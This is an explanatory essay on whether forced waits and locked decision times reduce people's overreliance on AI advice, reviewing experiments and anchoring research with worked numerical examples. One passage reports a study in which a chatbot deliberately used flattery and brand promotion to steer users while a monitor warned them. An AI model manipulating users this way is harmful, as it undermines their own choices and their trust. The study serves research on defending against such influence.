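# Mandatory delays and slowed AI responses as a way to reduce bias in human decisions

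## How a delay is supposed to help

People increasingly make decisions with advice from an AI system, meaning anything it recommends, predicts or answers, with or without an explanation. A doctor may see a suggested diagnosis beside the patient's symptoms, or a bank employee may see a predicted default beside a loan application, but the person makes the final decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) point out in *To Trust or to Think* that people often accept wrong advice, even on cases they would have got right alone. A mandatory delay is one proposed remedy. The interface makes the person wait, either before the advice appears or before an answer can go through, and the designers hope the person will spend that time thinking about the case.

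Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the idea from medicine, where clinicians use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to prevent errors that come from biased or hasty reasoning rather than from missing knowledge. These tools are called cognitive forcing functions, which are design features applied at the moment of decision and meant to make a person think analytically. They are based on dual-process theory, which holds that people decide mostly by quick habit and only occasionally by slow, effortful reasoning. A delay is one forcing function. Others make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, or show the advice only to people who click for it.

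Most of the evidence on how people use AI advice comes from participants with no training in the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured whether people follow advice when they should. Twenty recruited lay users or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI whose errors the experimenters had planned.

### One decision on a timeline

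Take an invented case. An accounts clerk checks invoices with the help of a fraud-detection system. At second 0 an invoice comes up on the screen. At second 20 the system's verdict, "fraudulent", appears next to it. At second 30 the buttons for "pay" and "hold" start to work. At second 60 the invoice goes back into the queue, whether or not the clerk has decided. Four different things can happen to the clerk's time here:

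- **Advice delay** is the stretch from second 0 to second 20. The clerk has the invoice and no verdict.
- **Minimum decision time** is the stretch from second 20 to second 30. The clerk has both and cannot move on.
- **Time pressure** comes from the deadline at second 60, if the clerk would otherwise have taken longer. Pay per invoice would have the same effect without a clock.
- **A merely slow system** leaves the same gap as an advice delay, except that nobody designed it: the software needs 20 seconds to compute. For language models the usual measure is time to first token, the interval between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer.

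A delay can create time pressure if the deadline stays the same. If a clerk has 60 seconds to decide on an invoice and the designer moves the AI's verdict from second 20 to second 45, the clerk gets 25 more seconds alone with the invoice but only 15 seconds to weigh the verdict, down from 40.

An advice delay and a slow system can impose the same wait, but people understand the wait differently. Tan and Yin (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, set time to first token at 2, 9 or 20 seconds and found that participants attributed the longer waits to the AI deliberating. A designer who fills an advice delay with a message that the system is working may therefore change what people think of the advice without getting them to think about the case. This could even work against the purpose of the delay, since advice that looks carefully considered is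 harder to reject.

The timing of the pause may matter too. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested two 10-second pauses, both labelled deceleration. Lay participants answered two-option science questions alone, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. When a participant's reported trust fell below 5 out of 10, the interface showed an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice. When trust was above 8, the advice appeared at once, but the participant had to wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer. The pause after the advice reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The pause before it was meant to reduce underreliance and raise accuracy, but did neither. These results don't isolate the effect of timing, because the two pauses were meant to correct opposite errors and applied at opposite levels of trust. Participants had also already committed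 to an answer before either pause began, and there were only 30 people per condition.

### Overreliance, underreliance and anchoring

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view, and 10 of their 22 studies use it. Applying it requires knowing only whether the advice was right in each case and what the person finally answered.

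On the traditional view, a clerk who pays a forged invoice on which the system also recommends payment has overrelied, even if the clerk would have paid it without the advice. A rival view, which another 10 of the studies apply, therefore counts only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ. It measures how often people switch from a wrong first answer to right advice, and how often they keep a right first answer despite wrong advice. This requires the experimenter to collect a first answer, which a plain advice delay doesn't do, so the traditional definitions fit delays in general. Percentages from different studies still may not be comparable, because experimenters use different denominators. Buçinca and colleagues report overreliance as a share of all cases with wrong advice, whereas Srinivasan and Thomason count only the wrong-advice cases in which the participant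 had first answered differently.

Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen first on the judgment that follows. It is a cause, where overreliance is an outcome. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give it an exact form for a choice between two options. A person's odds for one option over the other are

odds = (evidence in the case)^α × (advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

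where each bracket is a ratio: how strongly that item favours the one option over the other. With all three exponents at 1 this is Bayes' rule, the standard for revising beliefs correctly. Anchoring on the advice means that β is greater than 1.

In an invented example, a clerk with no prior leaning checks an invoice whose details favour "genuine" by 3 to 1. The system, which is right two times in three, flags it as fraudulent, so its verdict should count 2 to 1 for "fraudulent". If the clerk weighs both properly, the odds are 3 to 2 for "genuine", and the clerk pays. With β = 2, the verdict counts 4 to 1, the odds become 4 to 3 for "fraudulent", and the clerk holds the payment. The clerk has seen all the evidence but has given the verdict too much weight. Rastogi and colleagues measure the bias by how often people agree with the AI, using cases where participants had the knowledge to disagree,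 since agreeing with good advice is not a sign of bias. They add that anchoring helps when the advice is right.

### The argument for an advice delay

The case for holding the advice back rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Advice that people see at once pulls their judgment towards it.
2. People who have to wait for the advice work on the case in the meantime.
3. The view they form survives the arrival of the advice, and they weigh the one against the other.
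4. The weighing leads them to reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

The best supported of these ideas is that seeing advice early pulls people towards it. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation only after deciding unaided. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes the pull as fixation, in which a person who receives a recommendation looks for evidence in its favour and doesn't examine the alternatives. A delay is meant to prevent this by letting people form a judgment before they see the advice.

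A timer can't ensure that people work on the problem while they wait. Buçinca and colleagues made participants wait 30 seconds for a suggestion, and they counted the wait as a forcing function because they assumed that each participant would use it to form a hypothesis and then check the AI's explanation against it. A participant who spends the 30 seconds looking out of the window is no better prepared to judge the advice than one who never waited.

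Even if participants form a view during the delay, they can still abandon it when the advice arrives. Earlier research had found that people follow wrong advice less often once they have made a decision, but *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an exception. Participants who decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better than their own overrelied about as much as those who got an ordinary, one-sided explanation. The paper suggests this is because an explanation aimed at the person's own choice is more persuasive. Those participants had recorded an answer, so a view only half formed during a wait would presumably be even easier to change.

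Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice may anchor on their own guess. If they do, the delay has replaced the AI's answer with their own as the anchor, and they disregard correct advice as well as wrong advice.

Independent judgment improves decisions only if people reject wrong advice more often than right advice, which depends on what they know. If their own view gives no indication of where the system fails, they will reject right and wrong advice alike, and a longer wait won't give them the knowledge they lack.

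Miller objects to the broader assumption that slow thinking beats fast thinking. He cites research on experienced decision makers, particularly a study of gastroenterology diagnoses in which intuition clearly outperformed step-by-step hypothesis testing. This is evidence against designs that try to override a quick judgment. It is weaker evidence against delaying advice, because none of the four premises requires people to think slowly during the wait. A specialist who recognises a disease in three seconds has already formed an independent view. For that specialist a long delay is mostly wasted, but a short one still prevents the advice from influencing the first impression.

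### The argument for a minimum decision time

Keeping people on a case after the advice has appeared needs a different justification, because they have already seen the anchor. The argument is that people start from the advice and adjust away from it, that adjusting takes time and effort, and that they tend to stop too soon. If they cannot leave the case early, they save no time by stopping early. Rastogi and colleagues tested a rule that kept participants from going on to the next case until the allotted time had run out. They contrasted it with earlier work by Park and colleagues, who made people wait before the prediction appeared.

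This argument does not require people to hold a view before the advice comes, so it can succeed where the argument for delaying the advice fails. If people ignore a case until there is a verdict to react to, extra time before the verdict does nothing, but extra time after it may help. They must still use that time and know enough to see a reason to adjust. Rastogi and colleagues include the second condition in their hypothesis, which predicts more adjustment only when the person knows enough to give a different answer.

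### From reliance to accuracy

Suppose a delay works as intended and people follow less wrong advice. Whether they also decide better depends on what happens to the right advice. For tasks with two options, Rastogi and colleagues give the relation:

accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, the fraction of cases in which its advice is right. The formula holds because there are only two options, so a person who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one.

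The following numbers are invented. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and a delay makes people more critical of it.

| | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 80% | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 80% |

A delay can reduce overreliance on AI advice without making decisions more accurate. For example, if the advice is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, a delay might cut the number of times people follow that wrong advice from 12 to 8. Overreliance falls by a third, and people get 4 more cases right. But if the delay also leads them to reject right advice in 4 of the other 80 cases, they spend more time and get the same total number right.

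For every percentage point by which a delay reduces how often people follow correct advice, overreliance has to fall by a/(1 − a) points to keep accuracy level, where a is the share of cases in which the AI is right. That is 4 points when the AI is right 80% of the time and 9 points when it is right 90% of the time, so the more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a delay to raise accuracy. Experimenters often show participants rather poor advice to get enough errors to study. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, the advice shown in the test phase was right in 58.3% of cases, so overreliance had to fall by only about 1.4 points for each point lost. A delay that raises accuracy under those conditions could lower it with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

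In the worst case, a delay makes people warier of all advice, good and bad. With the same 80% system, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows 90% of it is accurate 74% of the time. If the delay makes them follow only 70%, their accuracy drops to 62%, even though overreliance has fallen by 20 points. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends friction, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, to slow users at critical points and reduce their reliance on AI outputs. By this arithmetic, reducing reliance helps only if most of the reliance lost was on bad advice.

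Schoeffer and colleagues work out how loosely final accuracy is tied to the share of advice a person follows. If an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7 out of 10, final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which 7 the person follows. A person who reaches 70% accuracy with the same AI may have followed anything from 40% to all of its advice. They also define over-reliance and under-reliance differently, using totals. A person over-relies by following a larger share of the advice than the share that is right, and under-relies by following a smaller one. In the invented table, the share of all advice followed falls from 84% to 76%, while the AI is right 80% of the time. By that measure, the delay has turned an over-relying person into an under-relying one without any gain.

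The pattern also appears in measured data. Buçinca and colleagues asked lay participants to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal, and pooled the results of their three forcing designs, one of which was the wait. When the advice was wrong, 48% of choices followed it under the forcing designs, compared with 64% when the advice and its explanation appeared immediately. Over all cases, accuracy at this step was 57% under the forcing designs and 56% with immediate advice, a difference well within chance. The task offered about ten options, so the two-option formula does not apply exactly. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong option, and about a quarter of the choices on wrong-advice cases were such errors.

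Someone might still want less overreliance even if accuracy stays the same. Srinivasan and Thomason give the example of a company that sells an assistant to clinicians and worries more about overreliance than underreliance, because it may be liable when a clinician makes a mistake by following the assistant's advice. That reason applies to the company, but for the patient, a misdiagnosis is no worse when the clinician followed bad advice than when the clinician dismissed good advice.

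## Making people wait before the advice appears

Designers have usually tried to make computers answer faster. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, notes that experiments from before the personal computer tied short response times to satisfaction, productivity and engagement, and that engineers have put great effort into speed ever since. But people who use software that gives advice also need to tell good advice from bad. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, suggest that a fast response is right for a word processor but may be wrong for an algorithm that helps someone decide on parole. Buçinca and colleagues later cited the 2019 experiments to explain why they included a 30-second wait among their forcing functions.

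### Good and bad algorithms at different speeds

Park and colleagues asked participants, some online and some in person, to make estimates in simple visual recognition tasks with the help of an algorithm. They compared separate groups to isolate the effect of the algorithm's speed, and found that participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less" when the algorithms responded more slowly.

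If that holds in general, it is the best result a delay could have. Most ways of making people more critical lead them to reject some good advice along with the bad, but here they followed good advice more often.

A delay could help people judge advice by giving them time to form their own estimate. In a hypothetical example, someone has to say how many birds are in a photograph. If an algorithm's answer of 210 appears at once, the person has nothing to compare it with. After ten seconds of looking, the person may have a rough estimate of 180, which would make an algorithm that answers 210 look reliable and one that answers 400 look unreliable. Even a poor guess is useful if it is good enough to tell the two algorithms apart. In interviews, participants in the in-person study described making comparisons like this.

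People may follow a good algorithm more when it is slow because a slow answer looks carefully worked out. Tan and Yin's participants, for example, attributed longer waits to the AI deliberating. On its own, this impression would also make people follow bad algorithms more, and Park and colleagues found the reverse. But it could act alongside the person's own estimate. Both would favour following a good algorithm's advice, but they would conflict and partly cancel when the algorithm is bad. That would produce a clear increase in following good algorithms and only a slight decrease for bad ones, which fits the wording of the finding.

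Most people who work with AI also do not compare good algorithms with bad ones. A clerk, for example, has one fraud-detection system that is usually right, and has to catch its occasional mistakes. Learning that the system is good does not help with that. If waiting makes people follow a good algorithm more, they may also follow its rare errors more, which would increase overreliance. Park and colleagues' result is about how well people judge an algorithm as a whole, and does not show how well they judge each piece of advice.

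Visual tasks are also unusually well suited to a delay, because anyone can get a rough idea of what is in a picture by looking at it for ten seconds. But in the parole decision that motivates the work, an officer learns very little from ten seconds with a prisoner's file, and nobody finds out for years whether the decision was right.

### Thirty seconds before the AI's suggestion

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues looks at single pieces of advice, some right and some wrong, from the same AI. Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then pick a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would identify the ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

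The experimenters simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the other 25%, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which contained few. Each suggestion came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible substitutes, each with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Participants could therefore spot a mistake without knowing anything about the AI, for example by noticing that its list left out the rice on the plate.

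Some participants did the task without AI. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs were:

- **On demand:** the suggestion and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button to see them.
- **Update:** the participant chose without help, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the answer.
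- **Wait:** the message "AI is processing the image" stayed on screen for 30 seconds, and then the suggestion and explanation appeared.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid-task website. They dropped 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 more who had seen only designs that the paper does not cover, leaving 199. Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was for practice, and three of the remaining twelve came with wrong advice. Participants in the wait design waited 13 times, for a total of six and a half minutes, in a study that took 15 minutes on average.

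The table gives the results for participants who saw the advice at once and for the three forcing designs taken together.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the main source when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion about the main source | – | 64% | 48% |
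| Full replacement correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Full replacement correct when the advice was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion for the full replacement | – | 30% | 26% |

On the meals where the AI was wrong, people with no AI found the main source 49% of the time, while people who saw the wrong suggestion at once found it 8% of the time, a drop of 41 percentage points. Making people wait, click or answer before they saw the suggestion raised accuracy by 19 points, but they still did far worse than people with no AI.

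On the first choice, which ingredient to take out, overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, a statistically significant but moderate drop (0.36 standard deviations). Correct answers on the same meals rose by more (0.66 standard deviations). For the full replacement, overreliance went from 30% to 26%, which is well within chance, although correct answers rose significantly, from 3% to 9%. The paper's main claim, that forcing functions reduce overreliance, is therefore supported only for the easier half of the task.

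Buçinca and colleagues predicted that the forcing designs would also improve accuracy over all meals, but reported that the results did not support this. The AI alone would have found the main source in 75% of the meals, so participants in every condition would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of how much worse participants did with the forcing designs on the other meals, where the AI was right. If the 56% overall combines 8% on a quarter of the meals with an unknown share on the rest, that share is about 72%. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives about 67%. So participants gained 19 points where the advice was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right, and since right advice was three times as common, the two effects nearly cancelled. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) also concluded, in *Explanations Can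 Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that the forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions too.

If people behaved the same way however good the AI was, the forcing designs would neither raise nor lower people's accuracy with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would lower it from about 66% to 63%. Since the inputs are rounded and the sample is small, the point at which the designs stop helping could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. It also probably depends on how often the AI is right, because people who see fewer errors have less reason to look for them.

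### How much of the effect came from waiting

The right-hand column of the table pools results from the three forcing designs, only one of which is the wait. Buçinca and colleagues planned to compare groups of designs first and individual designs afterwards. In the second step, they found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but the experiment was too small to show that the wait worked as well as the others.

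The analysis of wrong advice covers 663 decisions across the five designs that had an AI. With three such decisions per person in each block, that comes to about 44 people and 133 decisions per design. Two groups of that size have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, and by more after allowing for each person contributing three decisions. If overreliance was 56% in the wait design and 44% in each of the other two, the average would still be 48%, as measured, and the difference between the designs would probably have gone unnoticed, even though the wait reduced overreliance by 8 points and the others by 20.

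It is less likely that waiting had no effect. In that case, overreliance in the other two designs would have had to be about 40% to produce the same average, and a gap of 24 points would probably have shown up. So the results are some evidence that waiting helped, but very weak evidence about how much. Reliably detecting a reduction of 8 points would take nearly 600 wrong-advice decisions in each group. At three per person, that is about 200 people per design instead of 44.

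There is also a reason to expect the wait design to be weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest looking at forcing functions in terms of costs and benefits, as ways of changing how much effort it takes to accept the advice compared with thinking about it. In the update design, participants cannot avoid the effort of choosing, because the suggestion appears only after they record an answer. In the wait design, thinking about the meal takes no extra time, since the 30 seconds will pass anyway, but it still takes effort. Once the timer runs out, accepting the suggestion is as easy as it would have been without the delay.

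The same approach suggests that a wait would help most when checking the AI's advice takes less effort than solving the problem alone. In five studies with 731 people in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. The meal task meets it, because a participant who has looked at the plate can quickly spot a missing ingredient. When checking is as hard as solving the problem, a person who has thought for 30 seconds may be no better able to tell whether the advice is right.

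The message shown during the wait also makes the result harder to interpret. If participants took it as a sign that the AI was working carefully, a blank pause or an instruction to study the meal might have reduced overreliance more than this wait did.

Later papers tend to leave out these distinctions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites Buçinca and colleagues as showing that people overrely less when they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of the three designs required people to do this. A reader who saw only this description would not know that a plain timer contributed to the result, or that the size of its contribution was unknown.

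### Later experiments

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a wait before the advice in a separate group, so their experiment is more informative on this point than the pooled figures. They showed an "AI is thinking" message to participants with little trust in the AI. This also tests Park and colleagues' finding that people follow good algorithms more when the algorithms respond slowly, but Srinivasan and Thomason found no such increase.

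The two results conflict less than they seem to. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants answered each question before the wait began, so they had already done the thinking that a delay is supposed to allow. The message could only add the impression that the AI was working hard, and that impression did not win over distrustful people. This counts somewhat against the idea that Park and colleagues' participants followed slow algorithms mainly because slowness looks like care. But an experiment this small could have missed a modest effect, and people who have come to distrust an AI may be harder to persuade than people using it for the first time.

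*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied AI support for time-critical medical events, where the advice came late for a different reason. As a description of the patient unfolded, a display gathered the information together, and some participants also got an AI recommendation at the end. Many had made an initial decision by then, and the paper observes that the recommendation often ended up serving as a cognitive forcing function. Adding the recommendation to the display made no significant difference to participants' decisions, and neither did the display alone compared with no AI.

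These participants used the wait because they had things to do. New facts kept arriving, and some participants used the display to pick out abnormal readings and check their reasoning. In the meal experiment, the whole case was on the screen from the start, so the 30-second wait added no information. A delay may therefore be more useful while evidence is still arriving than afterward, though nobody in the medical study got the recommendation early, so there is no direct comparison. The recommendation's lack of effect also fits Schoeffer and colleagues' warning that people who have already decided may hold on to their own answer. If so, delaying advice to reduce bias may also make good advice less helpful.

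Forcing functions have had a mixed record since 2021. The least encouraging result comes from *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026), in which 373 people received biased AI recommendations about the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of those recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Their paper doesn't say what the interventions were, so the failure is evidence against forcing functions in general but can't be counted as a failed test of waiting.

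The task may explain part of the difference. In the meal experiment, people could check a wrong suggestion against the photograph. People judging whether a patient will be violent have no such check, and they may already share the AI's bias. Someone who does would reach the same answer after 30 seconds of independent thought. The second half of the argument for delays would then fail, because it requires people to form a view good enough to expose the AI's mistakes.

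#### Language models

Experiments with language models have mostly tested forcing functions other than delays. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists the delay among Buçinca and colleagues' designs and notes that nobody had established whether such designs work when people use AI-generated text to create content. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes a study of hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. The study tested designs called read first, highlight and formulate, all meant to get users to consider their own decision before turning to the model's. *Who Does What?* also cites the study's finding that forcing functions may make people defer more to the machine. The 2026 writing experiment used short evaluative questions.

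The most detailed result comes from an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and promoting particular brands, which steered people towards certain choices. A separate program monitored the conversation. In some conditions it warned participants when it detected such a tactic, and in others it briefed them beforehand. Half of the warned participants and half of the briefed ones also had to write a response, which served as the forcing function.

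Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any intervention, 53.7% with a warning at the moment of manipulation, and 63.0% with the same warning plus a compulsory written response. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others, so there is no sign that requiring a response helped, and the data are too limited to show that it hurt. Neither of the two forcing conditions was significantly better than no intervention.

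Requiring a written response demands more of people than a timer does, so this result isn't encouraging for timers in chatbots. But the participants had to respond after the manipulation had appeared on their screens, whereas an advice delay takes effect before the advice appears. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also note that most evidence for forcing functions comes from single, bounded decisions, while a conversation mixes harmful replies with useful ones. A chatbot that paused before every reply would delay the useful ones as much as the harmful ones.

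A conversation also differs in what the person can do during the pause. The clerk with an invoice has a case to study and a fixed choice to make, but someone who asks a chatbot to suggest a hotel has no list of hotels to look at, and asked in order to avoid making one. For open questions like this, it seems unlikely that the person could form an independent answer within any delay a designer could reasonably impose. A delay might help more when users bring their own material, such as a contract they have to read before a model summarises it.

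### Does a delay only postpone the recommendation?

Even if people use the wait well, they still get a recommendation from the AI at the end. Miller objects to this whole approach, which he calls recommendation-driven decision support. He imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you propose. Miller thinks current AI tools behave like Bluster. Making people wait delays Bluster's advice but doesn't change its content, which is still one answer with reasons in its favour.

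Miller supports the objection with research into how experts decide, which found that they use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options and then look for evidence on each in turn. Good experts look for evidence against an option as well as for it. Delaying the advice can give a person time to come up with some options, but the AI then supplies a case for only one of them. A person who preferred another option gets no help in testing it, and may abandon it only because the screen shows no evidence for it.

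During the 20 seconds before the verdict, the clerk notices that the supplier is familiar and the amount is unusually high, and thinks the invoice may be genuine but mistyped. Then the system labels it fraudulent and points to a new bank account. The clerk has learned something about fraud but nothing about whether the amount was mistyped. Under Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the clerk would suggest a typing error and the system would show the evidence for it, perhaps an earlier order for a tenth of the amount, and the evidence against it, the new account.

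Miller therefore thinks forcing designs only partly help people with their options. He says Buçinca and colleagues' designs slightly reduced overreliance without a significant difference in performance, and he thinks their results favour a tool that doesn't fixate people on a recommendation in the first place.

Those results can also answer part of his objection. If people who reject a bad suggestion couldn't find an alternative without help, many of them should have picked some other wrong ingredient. But on the first choice, wrong answers other than the AI's made up about the same share of choices, 27% when the advice appeared at once and 26% under the forcing designs. Fewer people followed the AI under those designs, and the whole difference, within rounding and the margin of error, went to the correct answer. On that choice, participants who were kept from following the suggestion could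 find the correct answer without further help.

On the full replacement, however, 65% of the answers on wrong-advice meals under the forcing designs were participants' own mistakes, and only 9% were correct. Even people with no AI got only 18% right. Miller's objection is strongest here, because with so many combinations, someone who rejects the AI's answer has little chance of finding the right one. It is weakest in a two-option decision, such as paying or holding an invoice, because rejecting one option selects the other. That holds only if the two options cover what the person might need to do. A clerk who suspects a typing error, for example, would want to call the supplier, which neither option allows.

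The alternative, evaluative AI, also needs evidence that it works better. Miller proposes it in a position paper and argues for it from research on decision making. His direct evidence that people want it is a survey during a talk, in which three of more than a hundred people preferred Bluster. People imagining a friend's advice at a talk on decision support may choose differently when they have 40 invoices to get through. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study liked the forcing designs least where those designs helped most, and evaluative AI would require at least as much thinking.

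The two proposals also share a weakness. Miller argues against explanations partly because people don't engage with them. In one of his own studies, expert board gamers with an AI assistant often ignored both its recommendations and the reasons for them. But evidence for and against an option requires attention too. Miller would answer that people attend more readily to evidence about their own ideas than to a machine's account of its reasoning. This is plausible, but people also like to hear that they are right, so a clerk who has settled on "genuine" could read the supporting evidence and skip the rest.

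Miller proposes evaluative AI only for decisions that are fairly important and rare, and for which the person is accountable and has time to explore. That excludes most work for which designers would consider a short timer, such as a queue of similar cases with one recommendation each. For that work, a delay has the practical advantage that designers can add it to an existing system, whereas evaluative AI needs a system that can produce evidence about options its own model has ranked low.

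For rarer and more important decisions, a designer could replace the recommendation with evidence about the person's own ideas. The tool would have nothing to show until the person entered an option, so it would not need a timer. The result would be close to Buçinca and colleagues' update design, in which participants must answer before they see the AI's suggestion, except that they would see evidence about their answer instead of the suggestion.

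## Keeping people on a case after the advice appears

Designers who lock the "next" button for ten or twenty seconds after the advice appears hope the extra time will help people move away from wrong advice. Whether this works depends on why people stay close to an answer they have seen, and psychologists have disagreed about that since the 1970s.

### Why people stop near the anchor

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates than people who had seen a low one, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen, the anchor, and usually don't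 adjust far enough from it.

Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, studied why people stop adjusting too soon. They concluded that people move away from the anchor until they reach a value that seems plausible, and go no further unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Someone guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start at 100 °C and work downwards because the air is thinner there. If anything from 60 to 85 °C seems plausible, that person stops at about 85, the first plausible value they reach, although the true figure is about 70. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) describe the process as a loop in which people test an estimate, adjust it if it isn't good enough, and test again.

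*Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) suggests that stopping early may be a rational use of limited time. In its model, people make the number of adjustments that minimizes the combined loss from expected error in the final estimate and time spent on it. Early adjustments remove more error than later ones, so at some point another adjustment is no longer worth the time.

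An invented example shows what a lock would do to someone who decides this way. Suppose an accounts clerk's expected loss from a wrong decision starts at 40 cents and halves with every 5 seconds of thought. Every 5 seconds costs the clerk 5 cents in lost earnings and 3 cents in mental effort. The first 5 seconds save 20 cents and the next 5 save 10. Another 5 would save 5 cents but cost 8, so the clerk stops after 10 seconds. If the designer locks each invoice for 25 seconds, the clerk loses the earnings either way, so only the effort counts. Thinking for 15 seconds becomes worthwhile, but thinking for 20 does not, because the last 5 seconds would save 2.5 cents and cost 3. The clerk thinks for 15 seconds and sits idle for 10.

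In this example, the lock keeps the clerk on the case for 15 more seconds but adds only 5 seconds of thought, because it removes the reward for finishing early without reducing the effort of thinking. It also raises the clerk's total costs from 26 cents to 39. If people really do trade accuracy for time rationally, a lock makes sense only when their mistakes hurt other people much more than themselves. Here, the lock is worthwhile only if the expected loss to everyone starts at $1.44 or more, about three and a half times the clerk's own expected loss.

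### Whether people adjust from advice at all

The case for a lock depends on people starting to adjust away from an AI's answer once they see it. Epley and Gilovich's own earlier work gives reason to doubt that they do. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who described their thinking mentioned adjustment only when they had come up with the anchor themselves, as with the boiling point of water. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) distinguishes more exactly between anchors that people produce themselves and know to be close but wrong, which trigger adjustment, and uncertain anchors from an outside source, which do not. AI advice comes from outside, and the person doesn't know whether it is wrong. On this account, people given AI advice never start adjusting, so extra time can't help them finish.

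In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson disagree that the distinction between the two kinds of anchor is fundamental. They argue that people adjust from other people's numbers too, but that the adjustment is hard to detect because people often don't know whether the right answer is higher or lower. If so, a lock might help more with a decision between two options than with a numerical estimate. If an AI predicts that a student will fail, the person can only move towards "pass", but if it values a house at £310,000, the person has to work out whether the figure is too high or too low.

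*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers a different explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether an outcome would fall within a smaller distance of the anchor. If this aversion is what limits adjustment, a lock may not help much, since an answer that feels extreme after 10 seconds may feel just as extreme after 25.

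The most direct test of time did not support the adjustment account. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) formalized the account so that it clearly predicted that people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Four preregistered studies with 898 people in total did not confirm this. In two of them, the researchers used a visual scale or a choice between two options so that participants could answer faster, and the anchoring effect disappeared. They propose discarding the current version of the model, although they still think that some theory of adjustment is the most promising direction for research.

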